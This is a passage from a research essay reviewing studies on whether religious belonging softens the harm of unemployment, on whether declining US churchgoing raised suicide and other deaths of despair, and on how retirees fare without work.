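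With a panel survey, researchers can subtract the answer someone gave before losing a job from the one they gave afterwards, so a and c cancel out. That leaves a change of b for non-members and b + d for members.

### Two studies of one German panel

Winkelmann (2008) ran this test in *Unemployment, Social Capital, and Subjective Well-Being*, using the same German panel as Kunze and Suppa. Between 1984 and 2004, the panel recorded 5,536 cases of people who had a job at one annual interview and were unemployed at the next. On average, life satisfaction fell by 0.85 points for men and 0.55 for women.

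Winkelmann looked at whether people did each of six activities at least once a week, four of which are shown in the table. The first two columns of figures give the difference in life satisfaction associated with each activity across the whole panel. The last two show how much less life satisfaction people who did the activity lost when they became unemployed, with 95% margins of error.

| Weekly activity | General benefit, men | General benefit, women | Buffering, men | Buffering, women |
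|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.02 ± 0.28 | 0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Seeing friends, relatives or neighbours | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.19 ± 0.26 | 0.09 ± 0.28 |
| Volunteering in organisations | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.08 ± 0.40 | 0.09 ± 0.79 |
| Attending church | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.33 ± 0.37 | 0.30 ± 0.44 |

All four activities were associated with higher life satisfaction, but Winkelmann could not distinguish the buffering effect of any of them, or of the six activities taken together, from zero. This matches the middle row of the invented example.

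The result is fairly convincing for sport but not, as Winkelmann partly acknowledges, for church. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that weekly churchgoing would spare men more than a third of the average loss and women more than half. The margins of error only just include zero, and they also include effects larger than these estimates. But only about one person in eighteen went to church every week, so the estimates rest on few people. Weekly volunteers were also rare, especially among women, so the study is a weak test of whether associations help.

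In *Religious Attendance Buffers the Impact of Unemployment on Life Satisfaction*, Lechner and Leopold (2015) found a more favourable result in the same panel when they concentrated on churchgoing and followed people for longer. Their study covered 5,446 people for up to three years after they became unemployed. The more often people attended services, the less their life satisfaction dropped, and it recovered over time only among those who attended weekly.

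These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Winkelmann's estimates for churchgoing point in the same direction as Lechner and Leopold's, and a test that groups churchgoing with five other activities can easily miss an effect that only churchgoing has. Winkelmann's second interview also usually came less than a year after the job loss, too early to observe a slow recovery. Recovery is probably the more important outcome if automation prolongs unemployment, although three years is still short compared with a working life.

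### Friends matter less than one might expect

In *Buffering effects for negative life events*, Kuhn and Brulé compared 13 possible buffers, including wealth, income, friendships, religion and personality, for people in a Swiss panel who had gone through unemployment, disability, separation or bereavement. Religious resources had the strongest effect. Money did not seem to buffer at all, perhaps because Swiss unemployment insurance replaces much of a lost wage.

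The study's preferred measure of churchgoing came from answers given two years before the event. This is a strength, because losing a job could not yet have changed whether people went to church. But the study included 52 analyses, one for each combination of event and resource. At the usual threshold, two or three of those would look significant by chance even if none of the resources softened the effect of any event.

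Friehe and Pfeifer (2025), in *Unemployment's Life-Satisfaction Cost and Loneliness*, report that Kuhn and Brulé found churchgoing to be the strongest buffer against the effects of unemployment in particular. Having at least one person who gave strong emotional support also helped, but having more friends did not and may even have made things worse.

Using German data from 2013 and 2017, Friehe and Pfeifer estimated that greater loneliness accounts for about 20% of the life satisfaction that unemployed people lose. On that estimate, a club or congregation that removed all the extra loneliness would still leave about four fifths of the loss, which helps explain why company alone does so little. The true share due to loneliness may be lower than 20%, since lonely people may also be more likely to lose their jobs.

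### Is it enough to belong?

How many people benefit depends on whether protection requires weekly attendance or just belonging to a religion. Only a small group attends that often, while far more people belong, including many who rarely attend services.

*Deliver Us from Evil* (Clark and Lelkes, 2005), which used a 2002–03 survey of 21 European countries, supports the second possibility. In its model, unemployment lowered the life satisfaction of people with no religion by 1.00, measured in the model's units rather than points on the 0–10 scale. Belonging offset 0.47 of this for Catholics and 0.44 for Protestants, so unemployment hurt both groups about half as much. The offset was larger, at 0.66, for followers of other religions, mainly Eastern Orthodox Christians. Neither attending services at least monthly nor praying weekly added to the protection.

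The conflict with Lechner and Leopold may come partly from how each pair measured attendance. Clark and Lelkes grouped together everyone who attended at least monthly. If only weekly attendance helps, including the monthly churchgoers would make the effect look smaller.

Differences between countries may also have inflated the estimated benefit of belonging. Clark and Lelkes allowed average life satisfaction to vary from country to country, but not the harm done by unemployment. In their sample, 93% of Poles and 98% of Greeks belonged to a religion, compared with 31% of Czechs and 28% of Swedes. If unemployment hurts less in Poland and Greece for some other reason, such as closer families or more neighbours out of work, Clark and Lelkes would have attributed the difference to religion.

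Clark and Lelkes also used a British panel that followed the same people over time. In the pooled data, unemployment seemed to hurt churchgoing women much less than other women, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once they compared each woman only with herself. Churchgoing men showed no significant protection in either comparison. This was a weak test, because the survey asked about both religion and life satisfaction in only two years. The British data also support the view that job loss rarely sends people to church, because people who became unemployed were no more likely than others to increase their attendance or take up a religion.

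Evidence from outside Europe also suggests that belonging helps, although much of it concerns poverty rather than unemployment. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Does religion buffer the negative effects of economic and subjective poverty*, interviewed 1,006 people in Hong Kong twice. People who felt poor at the first interview tended to be less satisfied with their lives at the second, but this link was weaker among religious people, regardless of how often they attended services. More than half of Hong Kong's population has no religion and no single faith dominates, so the result is unlikely to depend on the comfort of sharing the majority's beliefs. *Religion, deprivation and subjective wellbeing* reports that religious affiliation also softened the effect of living in a deprived neighbourhood in New Zealand.

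*Religion as an Unemployment Insurance and the Basis of Support* (2015), an Inter-American Development Bank study, examined unemployment itself in Latin America and the Caribbean. It matched religious people with similar non-religious people and accounted for their social ties and personal traits, which earlier work had mostly ignored. The study concluded that religion acts as a buffer, on the grounds that unemployed religious people are happier than unemployed people without a religion. That comparison alone doesn't establish buffering, because it would also hold in the invented example with no buffering. Matching can also account only for differences that a survey has measured.

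Attendance at religious services seems to matter in the 2010 European Social Survey. Across 24 countries, people who had suffered severe financial hardship were less happy than people who had suffered none, by about 0.9 points among those who never went to services and about 0.6 points among those who went often. The contrast was larger for social contact. The gap was about 1.3 points among people who rarely saw friends, relatives or colleagues, and about 0.5 among those who saw them very often. This conflicts with Winkelmann's weak result for friends. One possible reason is that the survey questioned people only once, after the hardship, when those who still had an active social life may have been the ones coping best.

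### Churchgoers in a recession

The largest American study tested whether the state of the local economy affects churchgoers less than other people, which is a slightly different question. Makridis, Johnson and Koenig (2020), in *Does Religious Affiliation Protect People's Well-Being?*, combined Gallup polls from 2008 to 2017 with county employment figures. About a quarter of the sample counted as active Christians, meaning that they attended services at least twice a month and considered their faith important.

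The life satisfaction of active Christians barely changed with employment growth in their county, while other residents became more satisfied when growth sped up and less satisfied when employment slowed or shrank. This was true of active Christians whether civic life in their county was strong or weak. Christians who were not necessarily active fared better through downturns in counties with strong civic life, which suggests that a well-organised community can help people with only a loose connection to a church.

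The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Makridis and colleagues report that one extra percentage point of employment growth raised life satisfaction by 0.21 standard deviations, or nearly half a step on an 11-point ladder, but raised the share of people who were "thriving" by only 0.05 percentage points. A shift of nearly half a step in the average would normally move that share by several percentage points, so one of these figures is probably in the wrong units.

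The study is also limited as evidence about job loss because most people keep their jobs in a recession, so a churchgoer whose mood holds steady may never have been at risk. Gallup interviewed different people each time, and if those who took the recession hardest stopped going to church, the remaining churchgoers would seem less affected. Makridis and colleagues attribute the stability to a sense of purpose that does not depend on money. This is plausible, but they had no measure of meaning that covered the whole period.

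### What following people over time can rule out

The clearest null result on religion comes from *Is religiousness a protective resource?* (Celik, Storme and colleagues, 2025), which used yearly answers over 15 years to study religion and life satisfaction at different income levels. More religious people were more satisfied with their lives than less religious people, especially if they had low incomes. But when Celik and colleagues looked at changes within the same person, the effects were small and were not in the direction we would expect if religion were protective.

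An earlier analysis of German data, *Authentic Happiness Theory Supported by Impact of Religion on Life Satisfaction* (2008), found long-term gains among people who became more religious. Although that finding concerns the general benefit of religion and the two studies use different methods, their results are hard to reconcile. Where people live may partly explain the difference. Sinnewe, Kortt and Dollery (2015), in *Religion and Life Satisfaction*, found that churchgoers were more satisfied with their lives in West Germany but not in East Germany, where decades of communist rule had left far fewer of them. Churchgoing may do less for people where few of their neighbours attend.

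Celik and colleagues' result is a good reason to doubt that becoming more religious would make a poor or jobless person feel better. It is weaker evidence against the idea that religion buffers the effects of poverty or job loss. Someone who has gone to church every week for 15 years shows no change in religiousness and so contributes little to the estimate, yet Lechner and Leopold found that this kind of person was protected. Faith held for decades may help in a way that recent faith does not. If so, congregations could do more for their existing members than for people who arrive after losing a job.

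Lechner and Leopold, Kuhn and Brulé, and Kunze and Suppa all used fixed-effects models, which compare each person with themselves at other times, so churchgoers who are naturally cheerful do not distort the results. But these models cannot remove the influence of traits that affect how hard a person takes losing a job. Churchgoers may have steadier marriages or more patient temperaments, and either could soften the blow without any help from religion. Winkelmann found that unemployment hurt people over 45 less than people under 25, and older Europeans are also more religious, so researchers who ignored age could mistake older workers' resilience for an effect of churchgoing. They can adjust for age because surveys record it, but they often have no good measure of patience.

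Events that coincide with the job loss are another problem. Illness can cost someone their job, lower their life satisfaction and keep them away from services, all in the same year. If researchers measure attendance after the job loss, those still attending will tend to be healthier. Measuring attendance beforehand, as Kuhn and Brulé tried to do, avoids this. Studying only plant closures would also help.

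Only an experiment could settle whether belonging to a group softens the blow of unemployment, and nobody can assign people to a religion at random. Researchers could randomly invite newly unemployed people to join a choir or a volunteer group, which would at least test whether associations help.

### When a faith honours work

Religion can also make unemployment worse. The sociologist Max Weber argued that some branches of Protestantism taught believers to see their work as a calling, a duty given by God. In *Does a Protestant work ethic exist?*, Van Hoorn and Maseland (2013) reasoned that if such an ethic exists, losing a job should hurt Protestants more than other people. They tested this on 149,462 people in 82 societies.

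With income and health taken into account, unemployment lowered the life satisfaction of Protestants by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale and that of other believers by 0.33, a difference of about 40%. Living in a historically Protestant society made a much bigger difference. Unemployment hurt people there more than twice as much as people elsewhere, and once van Hoorn and Maseland included this effect, a person's own Protestantism no longer mattered overall. Their most detailed model gives these losses:

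| Loss of life satisfaction when unemployed | Other believers | Protestants |
|---|---|---|
| In historically Protestant societies | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| In other societies | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Unemployment hurts Protestants the most where Protestantism has shaped the culture. Elsewhere it may even hurt them less than it hurts other believers, although the evidence for that is weak.

Van Hoorn and Maseland's finding seems to contradict Clark and Lelkes, who found that religion protected Protestants. The results differ because the two studies used different comparison groups. Clark and Lelkes compared Protestants with people who had no religion, whom van Hoorn and Maseland left out. Unemployment could easily hurt Protestants less than it hurts non-believers but more than it hurts Catholics or Muslims.

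A congregation can support people and shame them at the same time. Members may bring meals to a man who has lost his job, pass on news of vacancies and tell him that God values him regardless. They may also praise hard work from the pulpit and ask him every Sunday whether he has found anything yet. The buffering effect, d in the equation, is the sum of these influences. If, to use invented numbers, the support reduces the harm of unemployment by 0.4 points and the shame increases it by 0.3, researchers would measure an effect of only 0.1. They might conclude that the church has little influence on him, even though it both helps and hurts him a great deal.

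Clark and Lelkes found signs of both support and shame when marriages end, though no study here measures the two separately for unemployment. Catholics suffered somewhat less than non-religious people from separation, but somewhat more from divorce, which the Catholic Church treats much more severely. Frequent churchgoers of all denominations also suffered more from divorce, while the effect for people who prayed often was smaller and not statistically significant. Clark and Lelkes suggest that being religious and divorced may be less painful than having to appear before the congregation. An unemployed member of a church that prizes work may also find it painful to appear there.

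Van Hoorn and Maseland's results for whole societies are harder to interpret. The historically Protestant group includes the United States, Germany and Sweden, but also Uganda, Zimbabwe and Latvia, so wealth alone doesn't define it. The results also held after accounting for different types of welfare state. But these societies may share other traits that make unemployment painful, and surveys that question each person only once can't rule this out.

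If the cause is a shared belief in the duty to work, that belief has spread well beyond the churches that first taught it. Unemployment hurt believers of other faiths nearly twice as much in historically Protestant societies as it did elsewhere. A congregation in such a society could stop treating paid work as a mark of virtue, but its unemployed members would still meet that attitude outside the congregation.

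## Did the decline of churchgoing raise deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol?

The fall in American churchgoing in the late 1980s and 1990s probably caused a small increase in deaths among middle-aged people, mainly from suicide. The evidence is weaker for alcohol and weakest for drugs, which have killed far more Americans since then. Losing a job also raises the risk of death, and the best studies of this are more convincing than those on religion.

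### Case and Deaton's finding

Anne Case and Angus Deaton, the economists who named deaths of despair, drew attention to them in *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife* (2015). The death rate of white Americans aged 45 to 54 had been falling for decades, but between 1999 and 2013 it rose by 34 per 100,000. Among those with a high school education or less, it rose by 134 per 100,000. Drug poisoning, suicide and liver disease accounted for much of the increase. Death rates fell among Black and Hispanic Americans over the same period, according to The Bulwark's *The Grim Trends on Loneliness and Mortality*.

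Case and Deaton trace the deaths to "a long-term and slowly unfolding loss of a way of life", as quoted in First Things' *The Toll of Unbelief*. Americans without a degree found fewer good jobs and earned less. Fewer of them married, and fewer took part in churches and other community groups. If Case and Deaton are right, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing a congregation from that of losing good work, because the same people lost both.

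Recent figures show that the three kinds of death do not rise and fall together. Trust for America's Health's *Pain in the Nation 2026* (2026) gives these numbers for the whole US population:

| Cause | Deaths in 2024 | Rate per 100,000 in 2023 | Rate per 100,000 in 2024 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug overdose | 79,384 | 31.3 | 23.1 | −26% |
| Suicide | 48,824 | 14.1 | 13.7 | −3% |
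| Alcohol-induced causes | 46,714 | 12.6 | 12.1 | −4% |

The rows overlap slightly, because a deliberate overdose counts as both an overdose and a suicide.

Overdose deaths have kept falling. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that there were 69,973 in 2025, about 14% fewer than its estimate for 2024 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Drug overdose deaths fall in 42 states*). They fell by 12% in the year to March 2026, though they rose in 430 counties (Jennings, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, 2026). Suicides have hardly changed. In July 2026, *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reported 48,789 for 2025, slightly fewer than the year before. By September, later data showed an increase of nearly 250 instead (KFF, *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025*, 2026).

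Overdose deaths fell by a quarter in a single year, too fast for changes in people's ties to work and church to explain. Experts cited in OPB's *U.S. street drug deaths keep dropping* (2026) attribute part of the decline to weaker fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and to fewer young people using drugs. Any effect of lost jobs or lower church attendance should be easier to see in suicides, which depend less on the drug supply.

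### Deaths stopped falling before OxyContin

Most research on deaths of despair starts with data from 1999, when the United States adopted a new system for classifying causes of death. *Deaths of Despair and the Decline of American Religion* (Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom, 2023) uses records of nearly every American death since 1969 to count suicides, drug poisonings and deaths from liver cirrhosis.

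Among white Americans aged 45 to 64, the combined death rate from suicide, drugs and alcohol fell steadily through the 1980s. Giles and colleagues extended that decade's straight-line trend to 1996 and got 33 deaths per 100,000. The actual rate was 38.5, about 17% higher. OxyContin, the opioid painkiller whose marketing helped start the opioid crisis, only went on sale in 1996, so it cannot have started this gap.

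In the graph accompanying NBER's *Blue Laws, Religious Observance, and Health Outcomes* (2023), the actual death rate stays close to 40 from 1991 to 1996, so most of the gap between it and the 1980s trend appeared because deaths stopped falling. Nobody knows whether they would otherwise have kept falling at the same pace.

Churchgoing had begun to decline a few years earlier. Giles and colleagues measured it with the General Social Survey, which covers about 1,500 Americans in most rounds. Among white people aged 45 to 64 without a college degree, the share attending weekly fell by about ten percentage points between 1986 and 1992. This group had been slightly more likely than other Americans to attend weekly, but no longer was by the end of the 1990s. Attendance fell among both men and women, in cities and in the countryside, but less among non-white Americans. Deaths of despair followed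 much the same pattern across these groups. They also tended to rise more in states where attendance fell further.

The sociologists Hout and Fischer, whose work Giles and colleagues draw on, attribute much of the religious decline to politics. As churches became associated with the conservative Religious Right, liberals and moderates with weak religious ties stopped identifying with organised religion. That would make it less likely that a worsening economy caused both the decline in churchgoing and the extra deaths. A common economic cause is still possible, because the middle-aged white people who stopped attending were often the same people whose job prospects were getting worse.

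The religious explanation has trouble accounting for France and Germany, where churchgoing also fell. Between 1973 and 1994, weekly attendance dropped from 19% to 11% in France and from 22% to 16% in Germany, according to the appendix for "Deaths of Despair and the Decline of American Religion" (Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom, *Journal of the European Economic Association*, 2025). Yet Case and Deaton found no rise in midlife deaths similar to the American one in either country, or in the other rich countries they examined.

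Giles and colleagues reply that few countries match the size and timing of the American decline. Their own figures weaken this reply, since weekly attendance fell by six percentage points in the United States between 1985 and 1994, but by ten in Luxembourg and eleven in Ireland. Perhaps losing a congregation raises deaths mainly where people also have easy access to guns or drugs, or get little help from the state.

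### When states let shops open on Sundays

Giles and colleagues used the repeal of blue laws to separate the effect of religion from everything else that was changing. In 1961 the US Supreme Court ruled in *McGowan v. Maryland* that such laws could be unconstitutional if their bans were unrelated to the state's legitimate aims. Many laws were vulnerable, including one that let shops sell radios on Sundays but not television sets. As states repealed these laws, churches had to compete with shopping and paid work.

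The study covers 24 states from 1969 to 2000. Thirteen repealed broad statewide laws between 1969 and 1991, and the other eleven had no such law in force during those years. Local politics and individual lawsuits influenced when states repealed their laws, and earlier research found no clear link between repeal and a state's social or economic make-up. That makes repeal a natural experiment, a change that affects some places and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

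Giles and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. To take invented numbers, suppose deaths rise from 50 to 54 per 100,000 in a state that repeals its law, and from 48 to 50 in states that don't change theirs. The estimated effect of repeal is

(54 − 50) − (50 − 48) = 2 deaths per 100,000.

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected every state, such as a national recession. Permanent differences between states don't affect the result either. The method assumes that deaths would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the repeal. Giles and colleagues found little sign that deaths in the two groups were diverging before the repeal, and their main estimates also allow each state to follow its own long-term trend.

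The table gives those estimates with 95% margins of error.

| Age group | Share attending weekly (percentage points) | Deaths of despair per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25–44 | −7.1 ± 7.0 | +0.5 ± 1.1 |
| 45–64 | −9.3 ± 11.0 | +2.2 ± 1.3 |
| 65 and over (65–84 for deaths) | −5.0 ± 11.3 | +0.2 ± 1.9 |
| All ages | −7.7 ± 3.8 | +0.9 ± 1.1 |

For middle-aged people, the extra deaths amount to about 4% of the average rate of 51 per 100,000. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 3.5 extra deaths per 100,000.

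The attendance result for the same age group is much less certain. If repeal had no effect, chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 11% of the time. This is partly because the survey had few middle-aged respondents in each state. The fall in attendance across all ages is far more certain. Middle-aged people also became 19 percentage points more likely to report a weak religious affiliation or none, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Repeal therefore almost certainly weakened religious life, but the size of its effect on middle-aged people, the group in which deaths rose, is uncertain.

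It is also odd that deaths barely changed among people aged 25 to 44, whose attendance fell almost as much. Giles and colleagues suggest that middle-aged people have fewer friends and so lose more when they leave a congregation. This is plausible, but the study has no data on friendships to test it.

More than half of the extra deaths in middle age were suicides, at 1.2 ± 0.5 per 100,000. The effects on deaths from liver disease (0.7 ± 1.2) and drug poisoning (0.2 ± 0.4) could easily be zero. So the blue-law evidence supports a link between religion and suicide but provides little evidence about the other two causes.

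The result depends heavily on how the researchers handle trends. Without separate trends for each state, the estimate for middle-aged people rises from 2.2 to 5.3 extra deaths. Giles and colleagues also tried a newer method, because ordinary difference-in-differences can mislead when states that have already changed their laws serve as comparisons for states that change theirs later. This method, also without separate trends, gave between 6.6 and 7.5 extra deaths. When they kept only the first three years after each repeal, the estimate was 1.8. Every version points to more deaths, and dropping any single state from the main analysis leaves the estimate between 1.8 and 2.7.

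### How much of the 1990s increase could this explain?

The published appendix leaves the estimates for each age group unchanged, so they can be scaled up to the larger decline in churchgoing that followed. The calculation has three steps:

- Repeal added 2.15 deaths per 100,000 and cut weekly attendance by 9.3 points, or 2.15 ÷ 9.3 = 0.23 deaths for each point.
- Weekly attendance among middle-aged white people without a degree fell by about 10 points, which implies 0.23 × 10 = 2.3 extra deaths per 100,000.
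- The gap between actual and expected deaths in 1996 was 38.5 − 33 = 5.5, so the decline in attendance would explain 2.3 ÷ 5.5, or about 42%.

Giles and colleagues reach 40% with rounder numbers. The margin of error on deaths alone gives a range of about 16% to 68%, and uncertainty about attendance widens it further. The calculation also assumes that people who left church because of politics suffered as much as people who left because shops were open on Sundays.

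The true effect could be larger than 42%. A congregation that loses a third of its members may no longer be able to visit the sick and lend money to families in trouble, as it still could after losing only a few. The large decline of the 1990s may therefore have harmed even people who kept attending, in a way that the smaller shock of repeal did not.

The added risk to any one person is small. If all the extra deaths were among people who stopped attending church weekly, about one in 4,300 of them died each year as a result.

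### Nurses, dentists and pharmacists

Death certificates do not record churchgoing, so the blue-law study cannot show whether the people who died had left their congregations. In *Religious Service Attendance and Deaths Related to Drugs, Alcohol, and Suicide*, Chen, Koh and colleagues (2020) followed individuals instead. They asked 66,492 female nurses in 2001 and 43,141 male health professionals, mostly dentists and veterinarians, in 1988 how often they went to services, then tracked deaths until 2017 for the women and 2014 for the men.

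| Attendance at the start | Women: deaths | Women: rate per 100,000 a year | Men: deaths | Men: rate per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never or almost never | 35 | 14 | 103 | 44 |
| Less than weekly | 24 | 7 | 61 | 28 |
| At least weekly | 16 | 3 | 63 | 19 |

Chen and colleagues then accounted for age, health, drinking, smoking, employment and social ties outside church. Weekly attenders still had a lower hazard (the risk of dying at a given time among those still alive) than people who never attended, by 68% for women and 33% for men. The gap in actual deaths was nonetheless larger for men, at 25 per 100,000 a year compared with 11 for women.

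These differences are close to what the blue-law study implies. Dividing its 2.15 extra deaths by the 9.3% of people who stopped attending weekly gives about 23 per 100,000 a year. The agreement is encouraging because the methods have very different weaknesses, but the two studies cover different populations and the numbers are rough.

The study's main weakness is that healthier people may find it easier to go to church. Among the men, 18% of those who never attended drank at least 30 grams of alcohol a day, roughly two American drinks, compared with 9% of weekly attenders. Among the women, 13% of those who never attended had a history of depression, compared with 8% of weekly attenders. Chen and colleagues adjusted for drinking in both groups and for depression among the women. They also repeated the analysis without anyone who died in the first three years, when existing illness would matter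 most, and the result hardly changed.

The researchers, however, had no data on drug use or liver disease at the start of the study and had not measured the men's depression beforehand. They calculated that an unmeasured trait could fully explain the men's result if it made churchgoing about 2.4 times as likely and death from these causes less likely by the same factor. Factors of 1.3 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. The women's result is harder to explain away, since the factors would have to be 5.7 to explain it fully and 2.6 to make it statistically insignificant, although it rests on only 75 deaths. But adjusting for drinking may hide part of the benefit if churchgoing leads some people to drink less.

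The link is again clearest for suicide. The hazard of suicide was 75% lower among women who attended weekly and 48% lower among men who did. Among men, the combined hazard of death from poisoning and liver disease did not differ with attendance.

About nine in ten of the women had jobs, and more than eight in ten of the men worked full-time. The study is therefore evidence of a general benefit for people in secure, respected work. We can't tell from it whether churchgoing protects people who have lost their jobs.

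### Prayer at home

Church attendance fell in the 1990s, but private prayer and belief hardly changed. In the survey that Giles and colleagues used, the share of Americans who prayed every day stayed roughly flat, including among middle-aged white people without a degree. Hout and Fischer found little decline in belief in God, life after death or miracles. A loss of faith therefore cannot account for the extra deaths.

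The study did not test whether private prayer is linked to lower deaths of despair, although The Economist's *Power of the pew* reports that it found no link. Prayer might protect people to the same extent every year, which would save lives without affecting the trend. Chen and colleagues asked only about attendance, so they can't settle the question either. People who stopped attending but kept praying lost their weekly contact with other people in a congregation.

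### Would any company have done as well?

Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, builds on this point in the Institute for Family Studies' *Did the Decline in Religiosity Cause Deaths of Despair?* He accepts that religious decline probably played some part, but argues that attendance measures social connection at least as much as belief, so a job or a bowling league might protect people equally well. If he is right, secular clubs could provide much of the protection that congregations do.

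Chen and colleagues found some evidence against this. Their measure of social ties covered marriage, close friends, relatives and membership of other groups, and accounting for it barely changed the result. For women the hazard stayed 68% lower, and for men the difference shrank from 37% to 33%. But counting friends and memberships is crude because it doesn't capture how often a group meets or whether its members would notice someone's absence. A club that met every week and looked after its members might do as well as a church, but neither study examined one.

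Lehman also argues that religion has a much smaller effect than the drug supply. This is clearly true after 1996. Among middle-aged white Americans, deaths of despair rose by nearly 10 per 100,000 between 2000 and 2004 alone, more than four times the blue-law estimate. Alpert, Evans and colleagues showed in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022) that OxyContin's maker marketed the drug less in states with stricter prescription rules. Overdose deaths then grew more slowly in those states, and churchgoing does not explain the difference.

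Giles and colleagues largely agree, since they set out to explain deaths in the years before OxyContin. They add that the two causes may have reinforced each other. Someone who drifted away from church in 2005 might have had strong opioids at home, which were hard to get in 1985. Religious decline may therefore have done more harm later on, but the study cannot use blue laws to test this because the last repeal it covers was in 1991.

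### Was it the church or the day off?

A harder objection to answer is that repealing a blue law does more than reduce churchgoing. It also lets shops open on Sundays, which means some people have to work then, and it may make alcohol easier to buy. Any of these changes might raise deaths without religion playing a part.

Giles and colleagues give reasons to doubt that easier access to alcohol explains the rise in deaths. Their study covers the repeal of general bans on Sunday commerce, and states usually regulated Sunday alcohol sales under separate laws. Earlier research by Gruber and Hungerman also found that heavy drinking rose after repeal only among people who had been religious beforehand, whereas easier access to alcohol should have affected everyone.

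They also checked whether the deaths looked like the result of economic change. The economist Christopher Ruhm had found that deaths from heart disease and road accidents rise when the economy improves, and that the link between the economy and mortality is strongest among people aged 20 to 44. After blue-law repeals, by contrast, deaths from heart disease rose among middle-aged people while road deaths fell, and deaths of despair rose mainly among people over 44.

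These replies make alcohol and general economic activity unlikely explanations. They are weaker against the possibility that people missed having the same day off as everyone else. A shop worker who starts working Sundays loses the family lunch as well as the service. Religious people may have organised more of their Sundays around relatives and friends, so they could suffer most from this even if worship itself made no difference. In Jahoda's terms, repeal took away part of the week's time structure, which other gatherings depended on as well as congregations.

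People without jobs already have Sundays free. If the harm came from losing a shared day of rest, a congregation could help them only when enough other people also kept that day free.

### What happens when the jobs go

Deaton has rejected the idea that short-term losses of economic opportunity drove deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol, and emphasizes a slow loss of meaning and structure instead. These deaths kept rising through the late 1990s while American unemployment was falling, which supports his view. But sudden job losses do seem to raise these deaths in the places where they occur.

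Justin Pierce and Peter Schott studied one such shock in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2020). In 2000 the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations, which removed the threat of sudden tariff increases and exposed some American industries to much stronger competition. Counties that depended on those industries lost more manufacturing jobs than other counties and had higher rates of suicide and related deaths, especially among white men. In *When Work Disappears* (2019), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that competition from imports also reduced marriage among young adults and raised premature deaths among men. This fits Case and Deaton's account, in which people lose work first and family life later.

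*Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality in the United States* (Venkataramani and colleagues, 2020) compared 29 manufacturing counties where a nearby car assembly plant closed with 83 where none did. Five years after a closure, opioid overdose deaths among working-age adults were 8.6 per 100,000 higher than expected from the comparison counties, an increase of about 85%. The increase was largest among young white men.

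That is about four times the blue-law estimate, but the comparison makes the economic explanation look stronger than it is. The closures took place after 1999, when opioids were plentiful, and the study focused on the counties most affected. Lehman's point about drug supply applies here too. In *Drivers of the Fatal Drug Epidemic* (2019), Ruhm estimated that changes in local economic conditions explained less than a tenth of the national rise in drug deaths between 1999 and 2015, even though a plant closure can be a disaster for a town.

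County figures also don't show whether the people who died were the ones who had lost their jobs. The Danish plant-closure study by Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen (2012), which found 79% higher mortality in the year of job loss, avoids this problem because it used national registers to follow individual men. Deaths at working age are rare, so the absolute increase was much smaller than the percentage might suggest. If 2 in every 1,000 such men would normally die in a year, a 79% increase would raise that to about 3.6. The 79% figure also covers deaths from all causes, not only deaths of despair.

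Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) found an effect of similar size in *Job Displacement and Mortality* among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania, whose mortality was 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. Denmark has far more generous unemployment benefits than the United States and far lower church attendance, with only 3% of Danes attending weekly in 1994. Those two differences may have offset each other, or neither may matter much in the first year. Neither study recorded how often the men went to services, so there is evidence that churchgoing softens the unhappiness of losing a job, but not yet that it reduces the deaths that follow.

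## What do retirees show about living well without a job?

Retirees are the most familiar example of adults living without jobs, and most of them live well. In the American surveys that Chan and colleagues review, more than 90% say they are satisfied with their lives, although their health and income have usually declined. But most retirees chose to stop working, and nobody expects them to have a job. Someone who lost a job to AI at 40 would not have made that choice, and other people might still expect them to work.

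### Paths through retirement

The psychologist Mo Wang tracked two samples of American retirees, 994 and 1,066 people, in *Profiling retirees in the retirement transition and adjustment process* (2007). Wang used a statistical method called growth mixture modelling to group them by how their well-being changed over time. About 70% stayed at roughly the same level. Around 25% dipped and then recovered, and many of these had health problems or had retired earlier than they expected. The remaining 5% or so improved, often after leaving stressful jobs.

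Wang found no group whose well-being fell and stayed low. But Chan and colleagues point out that the samples included only people who lived at least about eight years into retirement. If the retirees who coped worst also tended to die early, the study would have missed them.

Studies elsewhere are less reassuring. *Well-being trajectories and dynamic resource shifts in the transitions of retirement* (2025) compares Wang's results with German and Australian ones:

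| Path | United States | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 69–74% | 76% | 40% |
| Improving | about 4% | 15% | 14% |
| Falling, then recovering | 22–27% | 9% | none found |
| Falling without recovery | none found | none found | 46% |

Even Germany's steady group became gradually less satisfied in later years. The Australian 46% combines two groups, the larger of which, at 28%, started out satisfied and slowly became less so. The other 18% started with low satisfaction and lost more, and it included many younger people who had been pushed out of work and had no partner. In Taiwan, one group's satisfaction started high and rose, while another's started low and declined.

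They attribute the differences between countries partly to pension systems. That may be right, but the studies also measured well-being in different ways, and the number of groups in such a model depends partly on the sample and the researchers' judgement. A model could easily include a small group in lasting decline within a larger one.

A higher income does not guarantee greater satisfaction in retirement. In *Retirement and life satisfaction among middle-aged and older adults*, Chia, Hartanto and Tov studied 532 retirees in Singapore and found that those who became less satisfied tended to have higher incomes and less social support than those who became more satisfied. Retirees with high incomes may have had more status to lose, although the study did not test this.

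### Does retirement take away purpose?

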